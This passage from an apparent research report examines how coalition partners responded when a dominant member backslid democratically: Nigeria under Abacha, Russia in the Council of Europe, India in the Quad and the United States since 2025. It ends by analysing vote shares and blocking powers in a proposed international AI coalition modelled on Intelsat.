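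A better statistical test would directly measure each partner's dependence on another member, such as for defence, energy, loans or technology, and show whether partners act less often as dependence grows. The evidence on oil-producing states suggests that they do. But the test would need enough cases in which a dominant member backslid while its partners remained democratic, and there have been very few since 1945. Evidence on what partners do in such cases therefore has to come from the histories of individual countries.

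## What has happened when the backsliding member was the strongest or among the strongest?

Nigeria under General Sani Abacha, Russia under Vladimir Putin and India under Narendra Modi were all large members of their groups, and their partners treated them very differently. Only Nigeria was a dominant member as defined here, and only in West Africa, where its neighbours relied on its soldiers and money. Russia had the largest population in the Council of Europe, but few other members relied on it for defence. India was poorer than the United States, Japan and Australia, its partners in the Quad, but they wanted its help against China. None of the three led an alliance of democracies as the United States does.

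### Nigeria: one regime, two organisations

Nigeria's military rulers annulled the presidential election of June 1993, which the businessman Moshood Abiola appeared to have won. General Sani Abacha seized power that November and later jailed Abiola. Because Abacha took power in a coup rather than through backsliding, other governments had a clear breach to react to.

The Commonwealth, a group made up of Britain and dozens of other countries, mostly its former colonies, did nothing about the coup for two years, although its leaders had committed themselves to democracy and human rights in Harare in 1991. On 10 November 1995, while the leaders were meeting in New Zealand, Nigeria hanged the writer Ken Saro-Wiwa and eight other activists after an unfair trial. Saro-Wiwa had campaigned against the damage oil companies were doing to Ogoni land. The next day the leaders suspended Nigeria, the first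 member they had ever suspended, and gave it two years to return to democracy. Only The Gambia, also under military rule, objected.

Barber (1997), in *The Commonwealth, Nigeria and South Africa*, attributes Nigeria's suspension from the Commonwealth to three coincidences. Commonwealth officials had arrived with a new procedure for dealing with members that broke the Harare commitments. The hangings took place while the leaders were together and already discussing Nigeria. Nelson Mandela, attending his first Commonwealth summit, had been urging patience with Abacha and felt personally humiliated by the hangings. Barber thinks the Commonwealth might have done little more than criticise the hangings if they had happened at any other time.

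The pressure soon weakened. In April 1996 eight Commonwealth ministers recommended visa bans, an arms embargo and an end to sporting links, but in June they postponed these measures. Human Rights Watch's *The Role of the International Community* reports that the Commonwealth never adopted them, although SIPRI's *Commonwealth arms embargo on Nigeria* lists an arms embargo as agreed that April. Abacha released five detainees on the eve of talks in June and three more around the time of a ministerial visit in November, but he kept many others in prison, including Abiola.

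Only an oil embargo would have hurt the regime badly, and it would also have hurt the countries imposing it. The United States was the largest buyer of Nigerian oil, according to The Irish Times' *Nigeria is given another year before imposition of sanctions*. A Nigerian campaigner told the news agency IPS that Britain had $10 billion invested in the country. Nigeria could also reward governments that undermined the sanctions. When a new British government took a harder line in 1997, Nigeria moved its state oil company's European office from London to Paris. According to Human Rights Watch, France and Germany repeatedly gave visas to Nigerian officials in violation of EU sanctions, and French oil companies won contracts.

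Abacha ignored the criticism, the arms embargoes and the cuts in aid until he died in June 1998, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nigerian Leader Dies; Military Picks Successor*. His successor, General Abdulsalami Abubakar, freed political prisoners and held elections. The Commonwealth ended Nigeria's suspension in May 1999, on the day the army handed over power. The sanctions may have given Abubakar a reason to move quickly, since the EU lifted most of its sanctions within five months of his taking office. But they did not change Abacha's rule, and he might have stayed in power for years if he had lived.

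Nigeria's neighbours in the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) did not penalise Abacha. They had sent a joint force to end the civil war in Liberia, and *Every Car Or Moving Object Gone* (Tuck, 2000) reports that in February 1995 Nigeria supplied 4,908 of its 8,430 soldiers, or 58 per cent, and most of the money. In July 1996, eight months after the Commonwealth suspended Nigeria, the West African leaders met in Abuja, the Nigerian capital, and unanimously elected Nigeria to chair ECOWAS. Their *Final Communique* (1996) expressed satisfaction with the "steady progress" of political liberalisation in the region and thanked Nigeria for an interest-free loan to build housing for ECOWAS staff. By the definitions used here, the leaders were enabling Abacha, because the chairmanship gave him legitimacy when other governments were trying to isolate him.

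The comparison seems to show that dependence decided how partners treated the same regime, but the two organisations also differed in other ways. Several West African leaders had taken power by force. Yahya Jammeh of The Gambia and Ibrahim Baré Maïnassara of Niger, who had led coups in 1994 and January 1996, were at the Abuja summit, and neither would have wanted a precedent for punishing soldiers. ECOWAS also had no agreed rule on the subject, since its protocol providing for sanctions when a member abandons democracy dates from 2001 (Hellquist and Palestini 2020, *Regional sanctions and the struggle for democracy*).

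ECOWAS had not punished the coups in The Gambia and Niger, so it would probably have tolerated Abacha even if Nigeria had been small. But it sometimes acted without a rule against coups. After soldiers overthrew the elected president of Sierra Leone in May 1997, ECOWAS imposed an embargo on the new military government at an August summit that Abacha chaired, and Nigerian troops drove the government out the following February. ECOWAS could therefore punish a coup when its dominant member wanted it to, but no other member had the means to organise similar action against Nigeria.

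Dependence does not explain all of the African governments' silence either. Nigeria paid up to a third of the budget of the Organisation of African Unity, according to Barber, which gave it a reason to keep quiet. The southern African states relied on Nigeria much less, but they too showed no enthusiasm when Mandela asked them to act. Barber attributes this to Nigeria's support for the struggle against apartheid and to an unwritten rule that African governments do not turn on one another in international meetings.

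### How did Russia win back its vote?

The Council of Europe admitted Russia in 1996, although Russia did not meet the conditions for membership, because the other members hoped that joining would help it meet them. The Council's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), made up of members of national parliaments, first withdrew the Russian delegation's voting rights in April 2000, over human rights violations in Chechnya. It restored them in January 2001, while the war there continued.

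The second withdrawal came after Russia annexed Crimea. On 10 April 2014 the Assembly voted 145 to 21 to take away the Russian delegation's votes, its seats on the Assembly's leading bodies and its right to monitor elections, according to Interfax (2014). In the resolution, PACE's *Reconsideration on substantive grounds of the previously ratified credentials* (2014), members also expressed concern about media freedom in Russia, but they imposed the penalty for Russia's actions against Ukraine.

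The Assembly renewed the penalty in 2015. From 2016 Russia sent no delegation, and from the middle of 2017 it also withheld its contribution of €33 million a year, about a tenth of the Council's budget. Russia demanded that the Assembly give up its power to challenge and penalise delegations. In April 2019 it announced that it would leave the Council if its delegates could not take part in electing a new secretary general that June, according to PISM's *Russia's Return to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe*.

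The other governments could make a threat of their own, because the Council's rules allowed them to suspend a member that had not paid for two years, and Russia would reach that point in mid-2019. Instead, France and Germany arranged a compromise. In May the foreign ministers declared that all members were entitled to take part equally in the Council's bodies. Six countries opposed this, according to unofficial reports cited in OSW's *Russia returns to Council of Europe* (2019).

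On 24 June the Assembly voted by 118 to 62 to change its rules, so that it could no longer suspend a delegation's right to vote, speak or be represented when it accepted the delegation's credentials. Two days later it readmitted the Russians without penalty, although its monitoring committee had found a "manifest lack of progress" on the Assembly's demands and Russia still controlled Crimea. Glas (2019), a Dutch legal scholar, wrote that "Russia has won."

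The new rule protected every member's delegation, so the damage went beyond this dispute. The Assembly could still refuse to seat a delegation, as it had done with Greece and Turkey after their coups, but it had given up most of the milder penalties.

The other 46 members could have covered the missing €33 million for an average of only about €700,000 each a year. A campaigner from the European Stability Initiative (ESI), a Berlin think tank, urged them to do so and to insist that Russia pay its debts, according to ESI's *Meetings on Russia's membership of the Council of Europe*. They did not, so Russia's leverage came less from what it paid than from the others' unwillingness to pay in its place. Glas doubts that the Assembly would have given way so easily to a member with a smaller contribution.

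The Council's officials also had a better argument for keeping Russia. Its secretary general, Thorbjørn Jagland, warned that about 145 million people would lose access to the European Court of Human Rights if Russia left. According to the Council, he said that cases brought by Russian prisoners were largely responsible for a major improvement in prison conditions and a fall in the number of prisoners. Jagland had an interest in defending his institution, but Russian prisoners had won many cases in the court. A partner that cares about people in a backsliding country may therefore have a reason not to drive its government out, even if the government exploits this.

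Russia made some concessions after its return. It released 24 captured Ukrainian sailors in a prisoner exchange and paid its arrears, though not the €8.8 million in interest. At home, however, its government became more repressive. In 2020 it changed the constitution so that the Constitutional Court could declare judgments of the European Court unenforceable. That August the opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned, and the authorities arrested him when he came back from treatment in Germany.

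In January 2021 the Assembly again accepted the Russian delegation's credentials, by 107 votes to 36. Glas (2021), in *They did it again*, points out that nobody even raised the possibility of using the penalties still available to the Assembly. A Russian delegate had threatened that his colleagues would walk out if the Assembly rejected their credentials.

Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and the Council of Europe's governments suspended it the next day. They ended its membership on 16 March, a day after Russia gave notice that it was leaving. The Council had spent five years retreating from a penalty over Crimea, but it removed Russia within three weeks once the threat to other members was unmistakable. Russia's treatment of its own citizens had grown steadily worse during those five years, but it had lost no rights in the Council because of it.

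### India and the search for a counterweight to China

In March 2021 V-Dem reclassified India as an electoral autocracy. India's score on its Liberal Democracy Index had fallen from 0.57 in 2013, the year before Modi took office, to 0.34 in 2020, one of the steepest declines in the world. V-Dem attributed the decline mainly to pressure on the media, universities and civil society, including the use of sedition and counter-terrorism laws against critics.

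India's government rejects the rating, and its foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, dismissed such raters as self-appointed custodians of the world. The 2024 election later provided good evidence for his position. Modi's party won 240 of the 543 seats, down from 303, and could govern only with the help of smaller parties. A government that had fixed the election would hardly have chosen that result. But in the months before the vote, investigators had arrested two opposition politicians who headed state governments, and the tax authorities had frozen bank accounts of the largest opposition party. India is therefore a disputed case, and the dispute over expert ratings matters more here than for Russia or Abacha's Nigeria.

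The Quad could not have meaningfully suspended India, because it has no treaty, budget or standards for membership. The other members could put pressure on India through their separate decisions about weapons, technology, trade and public criticism. They wanted India as a partner because it has a very large army on China's border, a long coast on the Indian Ocean and an economy that could supply some of the goods they bought from China. India also became keener on the partnership after a clash with Chinese troops in the Himalayas killed 20 of its soldiers in June 2020.

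The Quad began in 2007, lapsed, and resumed in 2017. Its leaders held their first summit in March 2021, the same month V-Dem downgraded India. They called for a region "anchored by democratic values" and met every year through 2024. Australia rejoined India's naval exercises with the United States and Japan in 2020 and signed a trade agreement with India in 2022. The United States agreed in 2023 to let an Indian company build American jet engines, and in 2024 it sold India drones worth about $4 billion.

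Two American decisions show how much India's usefulness mattered. India bought the same Russian S-400 missiles as Turkey and began to receive them in late 2021, but the United States never imposed sanctions on it. This was partly because India had no F-35 aircraft for the missiles to endanger, but American politicians who opposed sanctions also argued openly that the United States needed India against China. In December 2021 President Biden invited India to his Summit for Democracy but not Hungary or Turkey, although V-Dem classed all three as electoral autocracies.

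American officials said they raised human rights with India in private. When the State Department called in March 2024 for a fair legal process for one of the arrested politicians, India summoned an American diplomat to protest, but cooperation was unaffected. American authorities acted more firmly over a plot to murder a Sikh activist and American citizen in New York. Prosecutors said an Indian official had directed the plot. They charged a suspect in November 2023 and the official a year later. India set up an inquiry and said the official no longer worked for the government. As with the pastor whom Turkey jailed, an ally reacted when the target was one of its own citizens.

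India's partners never sanctioned it over its domestic politics, and there is no sign that their cooperation made its government more tolerant. Indian voters limited Modi's power in 2024 without the partners' help.

### Does need predict tolerance better than repression does?

| Member and group | What partners needed from it | What they did | Did domestic rule change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria in the Commonwealth | Oil, for a few members | Suspended it two years after the coup, for three and a half years | Only after Abacha died |
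| Nigeria in ECOWAS | Troops and money | Elected it chair, three years after the coup | Only after Abacha died |
| Russia in the Council of Europe | A tenth of the budget | Withdrew its votes in 2014, returned them in 2019, ended its membership in 2022 | It became more repressive |
| India in the Quad | Help against China | Deepened cooperation from 2017 | No clear improvement, though Modi lost his majority in 2024 |

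These cases tentatively suggest that whether partners accommodate a member depends more on whether they rely on it, or need it against an outside rival, than on how severe its repression is. Abacha's neighbours chose him to lead them even though his government hanged its opponents. Rivalry with the Soviet Union similarly made NATO more accommodating towards Salazar and the Greek colonels. Fourteen EU governments isolated Austria in 2000, although it had done nothing to its courts or elections.

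Hellquist and Palestini, who compared regional organisations, also report that those in the Americas have used sanctions mainly to protect elected leaders in relatively weak states, and that governments, not courts, decide when to impose them.

The rule rests on a few cases selected because the member was large, and it is easy to apply in hindsight. Every country supplies something that others need, so a researcher who knows that partners were lenient can always find a dependence to explain it. Germany bought about half its gas from Russia in 2021 and still supported ending Russia's membership a few months later. A fair test would measure dependence before the backsliding began. It would also allow for members that become a threat themselves, since Russia lost its protection when its partners came to see it as the outside rival.

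Powerful members do not always escape punishment. In 1995 the Commonwealth suspended Nigeria but not The Gambia or Sierra Leone, two much smaller members that were also under military rule. A country's size and fame can attract attention as well as protect it.

Large members have also sometimes changed their domestic conduct to satisfy others. Russia promised to abolish the death penalty when it joined the Council of Europe, stopped executing prisoners in 1996, and had not resumed when it left in 2022. In 2009 its Constitutional Court cited Russia's international commitments when it extended the ban on death sentences. This is restraint by the definition used here. But a government can give up executions without endangering its hold on power, just as Orbán could give way on Hungary's budget deficit.

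India offers a less certain example. In 1975 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency, jailed her opponents and censored the press. In January 1977 she unexpectedly called an election, which she lost. Historians' possible explanations for her decision include her sensitivity to criticism from abroad and bad advice about how popular she was.

The most important counterexample is the United States, the only dominant leader of a democratic alliance among these cases. In December 1952 the American government urged the Supreme Court to rule against racial segregation in schools. Its brief included a letter from Secretary of State Dean Acheson calling discrimination a "constant embarrassment" in foreign relations. In *Cold War Civil Rights* (2000), the legal historian Mary Dudziak argues that such concerns helped persuade presidents from Truman to Johnson to support reform. Rivalry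 with the Soviet Union made the United States more responsive to foreign opinion about its domestic politics because the two countries were competing for the support of newly independent states in Asia and Africa.

Those states imposed no sanctions, and most of them were not American allies. Segregation was also an old injustice that the national government was being asked to end, not a president's attempt to stay in power. Black Americans' lawsuits and protests did far more to end it than diplomats' embarrassment did, and the lawsuits succeeded in 1954 before a court the president did not control.

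## How have allies responded to the United States since 2025?

Donald Trump's second term, which began in January 2025, is the closest existing test of whether partners restrain a dominant member that backslides. He leads the same alliances as the Cold War presidents who backed civil rights reform and worried about how segregation looked abroad. Most of the countries that might join an AI coalition still rely on American protection.

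### How far has American democracy declined?

Nord and colleagues no longer class the United States as a liberal democracy, a status it had held for more than 50 years. Its score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025. In 2025 alone, its rank dropped from 20th to 51st of 179 countries. That year's decline was the largest one-year fall in American data, which go back to 1789. Hungary under Orbán took more than four years to fall as far, and Turkey under Erdoğan about ten.

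Congress's checks on the president weakened the most. V-Dem's score for them fell from 0.86 to 0.61, the lowest in over a century, because the Republican majority let the president take over much of its power over spending, legislation and oversight. The score for judicial checks fell much less, from 0.90 to 0.84. The election scores did not change, but V-Dem rates elections only in the years they take place, so the 2025 figures still describe the free and fair vote of 2024. V-Dem will rate the November 2026 midterm elections in its next report.

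V-Dem still classifies the United States as an electoral democracy. According to Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026), this means it still has free and fair elections but has lost the strong checks and individual protections of a liberal democracy. America's allies are therefore dealing with a country well above Orbán's Hungary or present-day Turkey on V-Dem's scale.

Other organisations also report a decline in US democracy, but a smaller one. Wike (2026), in *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America’s democracy*, reports that Freedom House, a Washington think tank, gives the United States 81 points out of 100 and still calls it free. The Economist Intelligence Unit gives it 7.65 out of 10 and calls it a "flawed democracy", as it has since 2016. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation in Stockholm, found that several of its indicators for the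 United States were at their lowest in 50 years, according to Burke (2026), in *Democracy indicators in US at lowest levels for 50 years, data shows*.

NPR reported that Olivia Wales, a spokeswoman for the Trump White House, dismissed V-Dem's analysis. According to CNN, right-wing critics call the institute "Soros-funded", a reference to the financier George Soros. Liberty Nation, a conservative opinion site, argues that scholars have a motive to warn about tyranny because the warnings bring them television invitations and book sales.

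These objections concern the raters' motives and do not show that any particular score is wrong. Little and Meng raise the more serious doubt, that alarming news may make expert raters harsher. V-Dem's yearly report also uses stronger language than its data require, describing American democracy as being "dismantled", though a disclaimer attributes its views to its writers and not to the wider project. But the V-Dem Steering Committee, which leads the project, reached a similar conclusion about the numbers. Its *Release statement for version 16 of the V-Dem dataset* lists the United States as the country that deteriorated most between 2024 and 2025.

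A defender of the president could also say that Congress chose to defer to him and that a new majority could take its powers back. That is a good reason to think the decline is reversible, but a weaker reason to deny that it happened, since V-Dem measures whether the legislature checks the executive in practice. The best evidence against a decline comes from the courts. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down many of Trump's tariffs, although he then called the justices "fools" and imposed a new 10 per cent tariff under a different law. One can reasonably accept that the presidency has gained a great deal of power at the expense of Congress and still doubt the exact score and the comparison with Hungary.

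### What did allies do about American domestic politics?

No allied government is known to have imposed a sanction on the United States since January 2025 over the state of its democracy. No group of allies has issued a joint statement criticising Trump's treatment of Congress, judges, universities or the press, and neither NATO nor the G7 has taken any formal step. The nearest things to a response were small:

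- In March 2025 Germany and Britain changed their travel advice after American border officials had detained some of their citizens.
- In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen promised €500 million to attract researchers to Europe. She called the questioning of free research a "gigantic miscalculation", but did not name the United States.
- In September 2025 Spain, Brazil, Chile and others held a meeting in New York in defence of democracy. Brazilian newspapers reported that the hosts had not invited the United States, which had attended the year before.
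- In October 2025 the heads of the two Dutch intelligence services told the newspaper de Volkskrant that they had become more careful about what they shared with American agencies. They mentioned the risk that politicians would misuse intelligence, and human rights.

The change in travel advice fits the pattern in Turkey and India, where allies reacted when the government harmed the allies' own citizens. The money for researchers may help the president a little, if Kelemen is right that emigration removes a government's critics. The Dutch decision comes closest to a sanction, because the two services withheld information the United States wanted, partly in response to its government's behavior. But they did so to protect that information, and they set no condition that Washington could meet to regain access.

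Allied governments can act together quickly when they want to. In February 2025 Trump authorised sanctions on staff of the International Criminal Court, and within a day 79 states, including Britain, Canada, France and Germany, declared their support for the court. Allies could have made a similar statement in support of American judges at no financial cost, though Washington might have retaliated.

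Governments could also have used existing international organisations. The UN's Universal Periodic Review lets governments question one another about human rights at home, but the United States has withdrawn from it, according to Carothers's *America Walks Away from Global Democracy* (2026). Germany, Canada and Australia belong to International IDEA, but its staff wrote the critical report, and the member governments did not adopt the findings as their own position.

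*Post-U.S. International Democracy Support* (Youngs and Carothers, 2026) describes the same reluctance in allies' policy towards the rest of the world. Several governments said they would do more for democracy now that Washington was doing less, but France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden have cut their democracy aid since early 2025. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, proposed an alliance of the EU, Japan, South Korea and Brazil against Trump's economic policies, but nothing similar on democracy. At Davos in January 2026, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, called on middle powers to cooperate, but he based his appeal on shared objectives and said that Canada would "take on the world as it is".

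### Where did allies resist?

Allied governments were much readier to object when American policy affected their trade, their territory or the use of their own forces and intelligence.

| American action | Allied response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions on the International Criminal Court, from February 2025 | 79 states declared support for the court | The United States sanctioned more of its judges |
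| Tariffs, 2025 | Canada retaliated; the EU prepared tariffs on €93 billion of American goods but suspended them | The EU accepted a 15 per cent tariff on most exports; Canada dropped many of its counter-tariffs |
| Strikes on boats in the Caribbean, from September 2025 | Britain reportedly stopped sharing intelligence on the area | The strikes continued |
| Demand for Greenland, January 2026 | European countries sent soldiers to the island and discussed trade retaliation | Trump withdrew a tariff threat and ruled out force |
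| War on Iran, from February 2026 | Spain refused the use of its bases and airspace | The war went ahead |

The dispute over Greenland, a Danish territory, is the best evidence that allies have restrained the United States. Trump had demanded the island for a year and had refused to rule out taking it by force. In January 2026 seven European leaders declared that only Denmark and Greenland could decide its future, and several countries sent small numbers of troops there. Trump then threatened tariffs on eight European countries. The EU discussed reviving its suspended tariffs on American goods, and the European Parliament stopped work on approving the trade agreement with the United States. On 21 January Trump said that he would not use force, and after meeting NATO Secretary General Mark Rutte he dropped the tariff threat.

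The allies may not deserve all the credit. American share prices had fallen sharply the day before, and some Republican senators opposed the plan. Trump also presented his retreat as a success, since Rutte had offered him the outline of an agreement on Arctic security. Even so, he abandoned a threat he had made days earlier, and European opposition was one of the main pressures against it. The demand for Greenland united the Europeans because every government has an interest in the rule that allies may not take each other's land.

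The EU, one of the world's largest economies, had the means to retaliate against US tariffs but chose not to use them. The Supreme Court did more than any ally to reduce the tariffs, although the president partly evaded its ruling. American companies and states had brought the case.

Spain and Britain refused to take part in American military action but did not stop it. The United States could attack Iran without Spanish bases, just as it invaded Iraq in 2003 over French and German objections. Britain's reported decision on the Caribbean responded to strikes on boats that the American government said were carrying drugs. According to *5 Myths About the Five Eyes* (Vucetic and Ben Jaffel, 2026), the British feared that the American military might be using their intelligence illegally. The Five Eyes are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which have shared intelligence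 since the mid-twentieth century.

Vucetic and Ben Jaffel report that day-to-day cooperation has nevertheless continued, because the officials who run it trust one another and keep working together when their governments quarrel. Washington Monthly (2025) illustrates what the partners gain from this trust with a 2021 operation in which American and Australian police used a fake encrypted phone service to catch criminals, leading to more than 800 arrests. The Atlantic Council's *By alienating its intelligence partners, the US risks losing more than trust* warns that Washington is weakening that trust too, since the United States and Israel apparently carried out military plans without coordinating with allies in real time. Risse-Kappen identified consultation as one source of allied influence, so a decline in consultation would weaken that influence as well as intelligence cooperation.

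### Why did they accommodate Washington at home?

Thomas Wright, a scholar of American foreign policy who worked on President Biden's National Security Council, thinks the Europeans are cautious because they fear breaking with Trump. In an interview that GZERO Media (2026) published in March, he explained that "they don't have a plan B for their own security". In his view, they accepted an unfair trade agreement without real retaliation to keep American support for Ukraine and for their own defence.

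The Europeans gave much the same reason. In July 2025 Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, defended the trade agreement by saying it was also about security and Ukraine. They had good reason to worry, because in March 2025 the United States had stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week after a quarrel between the two presidents. According to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, European members of NATO bought 64 per cent of their imported weapons from the United States between 2020 and 2024. Those weapons need American spare parts and software for decades.

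Washington also made clear that it might retaliate. Vucetic and Ben Jaffel cite a leaked Pentagon memo that suggested withdrawing American support for British sovereignty over the Falkland Islands because Britain had shown no enthusiasm for the war on Iran. They also write that Canada was threatened with removal from the Five Eyes over tariffs. That claim is less certain, since the ANU National Security College's *Five Eyes wide shut* says the reports concerned a suggestion by Trump's adviser Peter Navarro, who denied it.

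Fear cannot be the whole explanation, because the Europeans depended just as much on the United States when they resisted it over Greenland. Their dependence made any quarrel risky, but they took the risk when an ally's territory was at stake. An American president who ignores Congress does them no comparable harm, at least not immediately. Spain's conduct also suggests that dependence matters, since Spain is far from Russia and has been the most openly defiant of the larger European allies. However, its left-wing government also gains votes at home by opposing Trump.

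Allied governments also had better reasons to stay silent. The United States still held free elections, and its courts, states and newspapers could oppose the president. Foreign criticism might have helped him, as the measures against Austria in 2000 helped Schüssel. European governments were asking Washington to stay out of their politics, and criticizing American institutions would have made that request harder to defend.

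### Washington's influence on its allies

While the allies avoided American domestic politics, the American government became involved in theirs. *A Less Democratic America* (Carothers 2025) lists France, Germany, Hungary, Poland, Romania and the United Kingdom among the countries where the administration had tried to strengthen illiberal right-wing parties or politicians. Carothers urged Europeans to agree on a common, principled objection, but they mostly objected one at a time. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance criticised German parties for refusing to work with the far right, then met the leader of the far-right Alternative for Germany. Chancellor Olaf Scholz called such interference improper among friends.

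The support later became official policy. Carothers notes in a 2026 paper that the National Security Strategy of 2025 welcomed "the growing influence of patriotic European parties". The State Department's bureau for democracy and human rights lost much of its staff and shifted its mission towards supporting right-wing political forces in Europe. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to avoid commenting on the fairness of foreign elections.

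In May 2025 Trump received Karol Nawrocki, the conservative candidate for president of Poland, at the White House, and his homeland security secretary urged Poles to vote for Nawrocki. Trump imposed high tariffs on Brazil over the trial of its former president, Jair Bolsonaro, for plotting a coup, but a Brazilian court convicted Bolsonaro. In December 2025 the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, and four campaigners against disinformation from entering the United States, to protest European social media rules.

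The United States campaigned most openly for Orbán. Trump endorsed him, and Vance went to Budapest in the week before the April 2026 election and asked Hungarians to vote for Orbán "to stand for Western civilization". By giving him political cover, the United States was enabling a backsliding government. Orbán lost badly. Vance said afterwards that it had been right to support someone who had stood by the United States for so long.

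American endorsements have had mixed results. Nawrocki won in Poland by less than two percentage points. Carothers thinks it plausible that American support made a meaningful difference there and in Argentina, where Trump made a $20 billion currency arrangement conditional on the success of President Javier Milei's side. But in Canada, hostility to Trump's tariffs and his talk of annexation helped the Liberals win in April 2025 after they had trailed badly in the polls.

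The administration says that it is normal to have preferences and to state them, and that Europeans are the ones restricting democracy, by regulating online speech and excluding some candidates. Romania, for example, annulled the first round of its presidential election in December 2024 and later barred the winner from running, decisions that some of Trump's opponents also criticised. Earlier American governments intervened in foreign elections too, often secretly. Carothers replies that the current administration does so more often and more openly than any in recent decades, and that such intervention weakens the rule against outside interference, whichever candidate it helps.

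MacAskill's argument about the median leader works only if the members' leaders go bad independently, but a dominant member can help like-minded parties win elsewhere. Washington has already intervened in several of the countries MacAskill wants as partners. It supported the far right in Germany and illiberal politicians in Britain, and Trump endorsed Sanae Takaichi, a mainstream conservative, before Japan's election of February 2026. After Alberta separatists visited American government offices in Washington, Canada asked the administration to respect its sovereignty. If such interventions work even occasionally, the members of a coalition are more likely to go bad together.

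### Would voters in allied countries demand more?

Governments might become less accommodating if their voters demanded it. *Democratic Backsliding Damages Favorable U.S. Image Among the Global Public*, by Goldsmith, Horiuchi and colleagues, reports survey experiments on 11,810 people in 12 countries. People who read about democratic decline in the United States viewed the country less favorably, but there was little evidence that they became less willing to cooperate with it.

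Two members of that team reached a different result on intelligence sharing. In *Democratic Backsliding Damages Foreign Public Support for Security Cooperation*, Inouye, Horiuchi and colleagues (2025) surveyed nearly 6,000 people in the four Five Eyes countries besides the United States. Information about backsliding in a partner country consistently lowered support for sharing intelligence with it. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which keeps researchers from choosing the most striking result afterwards. They argue that the earlier experiments asked about kinds of cooperation whose risks hardly depend on whether the partner is democratic, but that intelligence sharing relies on the partner's rules and procedures, and a government free of legal limits could misuse what it receives.

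The experiment is good evidence that backsliding causes the loss of support, because it randomly assigned what respondents read. It is hard to tell from this finding alone how much political pressure would follow. In a survey of 6,000 people split into two equal groups, a gap of about 2.5 percentage points would be statistically significant when opinion is evenly divided. A government could ignore a shift of that size but would have trouble ignoring one of 20 points. Respondents also answered soon after reading the information, without hearing an official explain which attacks American intelligence had prevented.

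Voters would also have to know what their governments share, but intelligence cooperation is secret. Vucetic and Ben Jaffel point out that oversight bodies often struggle to restrain the agencies. The Dutch service chiefs decided for themselves to be more cautious. Public opinion would probably have more influence on a new treaty that parliaments had to ratify, such as one founding an AI coalition, than on arrangements that have run quietly for decades.

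### Is two years too short a test?

Partners have often been slow to respond, as the EU was with Hungary and the Commonwealth with Nigeria. The allies may also be reducing their dependence on the United States first so that they can be firmer later. At The Hague in June 2025, NATO's members agreed to spend 5 per cent of their economic output on defence and related needs by 2035. Youngs and Carothers describe new EU partnerships with Australia, Canada, India and the South American trade bloc Mercosur. Canada has also joined the EU's new defence fund, and Denmark chose a European air-defence system over the American Patriot in September 2025.

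The earlier example with invented numbers shows why this order could make sense. Each partner expected to gain 0.3 by joining a sanction against a dominant member and to lose 1.1, including 1.0 from retaliation. If rearmament and new trading partners cut the damage from retaliation to less than 0.2, each partner would gain by joining even if the others stayed out. A government that criticised Washington before then might lose American protection and achieve nothing.

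But the allies are unlikely to be ready in time. Trump's term ends in January 2029, six years before the deadline for NATO's spending target, and most of the decline in V-Dem's scores for American democracy took place in a single year. Nguyen concludes from Hungary's case that partners should act at the first signs of trouble, which applies even more when the decline is faster. There is also little evidence that the allies intend to use their new independence on behalf of American democracy. The EU describes its new partnerships as alliances to uphold democratic values, but Youngs and Carothers find that in practice they are mainly about trade and defence.

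Greater independence would make American retaliation less painful for the allies, but a Europe that bought fewer American weapons would also have less business to withhold. To influence a president's conduct at home, the allies would need to control something the United States could not easily replace.

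## Would an AI coalition give partners more leverage than the EU or NATO had?

An AI coalition could give allies some control over a technology the United States wants, on terms all members accepted before any dispute. The EU and NATO are not direct tests of such an arrangement, so the best available evidence is the wording of the proposals, the conduct of the countries that supply chips, and the precedent of Intelsat, a US-led satellite organisation of the 1960s. MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", the most detailed proposal, is named after it.

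### How many votes would the partners have?

The plan allocates votes according to shares. The United States buys 52 per cent, and the eight other founders buy 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent goes to all countries "in good standing", meaning those that have not trained frontier models without permission or attacked members. Other countries and companies can buy the remaining 23 per cent. Founders invest in proportion to their shares, so the eight partners would pay $150 billion of a $1 trillion training run, which is what MacAskill expects the largest run to cost by the end of the decade.

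In the main text of the plan Forethought published, a major decision needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). The draft treaty in the appendix keeps the voting threshold but omits the founder requirement. This is probably an oversight, because MacAskill presents the treaty as a fuller version of the same plan.

The omission matters because companies can own shares but cannot vote. Every share a company buys removes a vote from the count and raises the American percentage of the remaining votes. The draft also leaves unclear whether the 10 per cent for countries in good standing carries votes, since some of those countries would not be members.

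| Who can vote | Total votes | American share | Votes the United States needs from others for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, and countries buy the whole 23 per cent | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| As above, but the 10 per cent carries no votes | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
| Founders and countries in good standing; companies buy the 23 per cent | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Founders only; companies buy the 23 per cent | 67 | 77.6% | None |

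In the last two rows, the treaty as drafted would let the United States take any major decision alone, including amending the treaty. If the 10 per cent carries no votes, companies would have to buy only 12 of the 23 points, because 52 is two-thirds of 78. The plan also sells these shares in stages, so the American share of the votes would be highest before other countries had bought any.

Restoring the rule about founders would solve this problem. Drafters could instead require two-thirds of all shares, including those without votes. But if only the founders could vote, the United States would need almost all of the partners' 15 points, and each of the eight would have a veto if their holdings were equal. Any partner could then stall as easily as Washington could, or demand something in return for its consent.

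### What could the partners block?

Under the rule about founders, any four of the eight partners could block a major decision. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which the plan includes because they help to make chips, could do so on their own. They could stop the United States from choosing which company builds the AI, loosening the limits on the AI's values, deploying a new model, releasing the weights or changing the treaty. NATO allies have less leverage because the United States can usually act outside the alliance, as it did in Iraq and Iran. Acting outside a project that held the only advanced AI would be harder.

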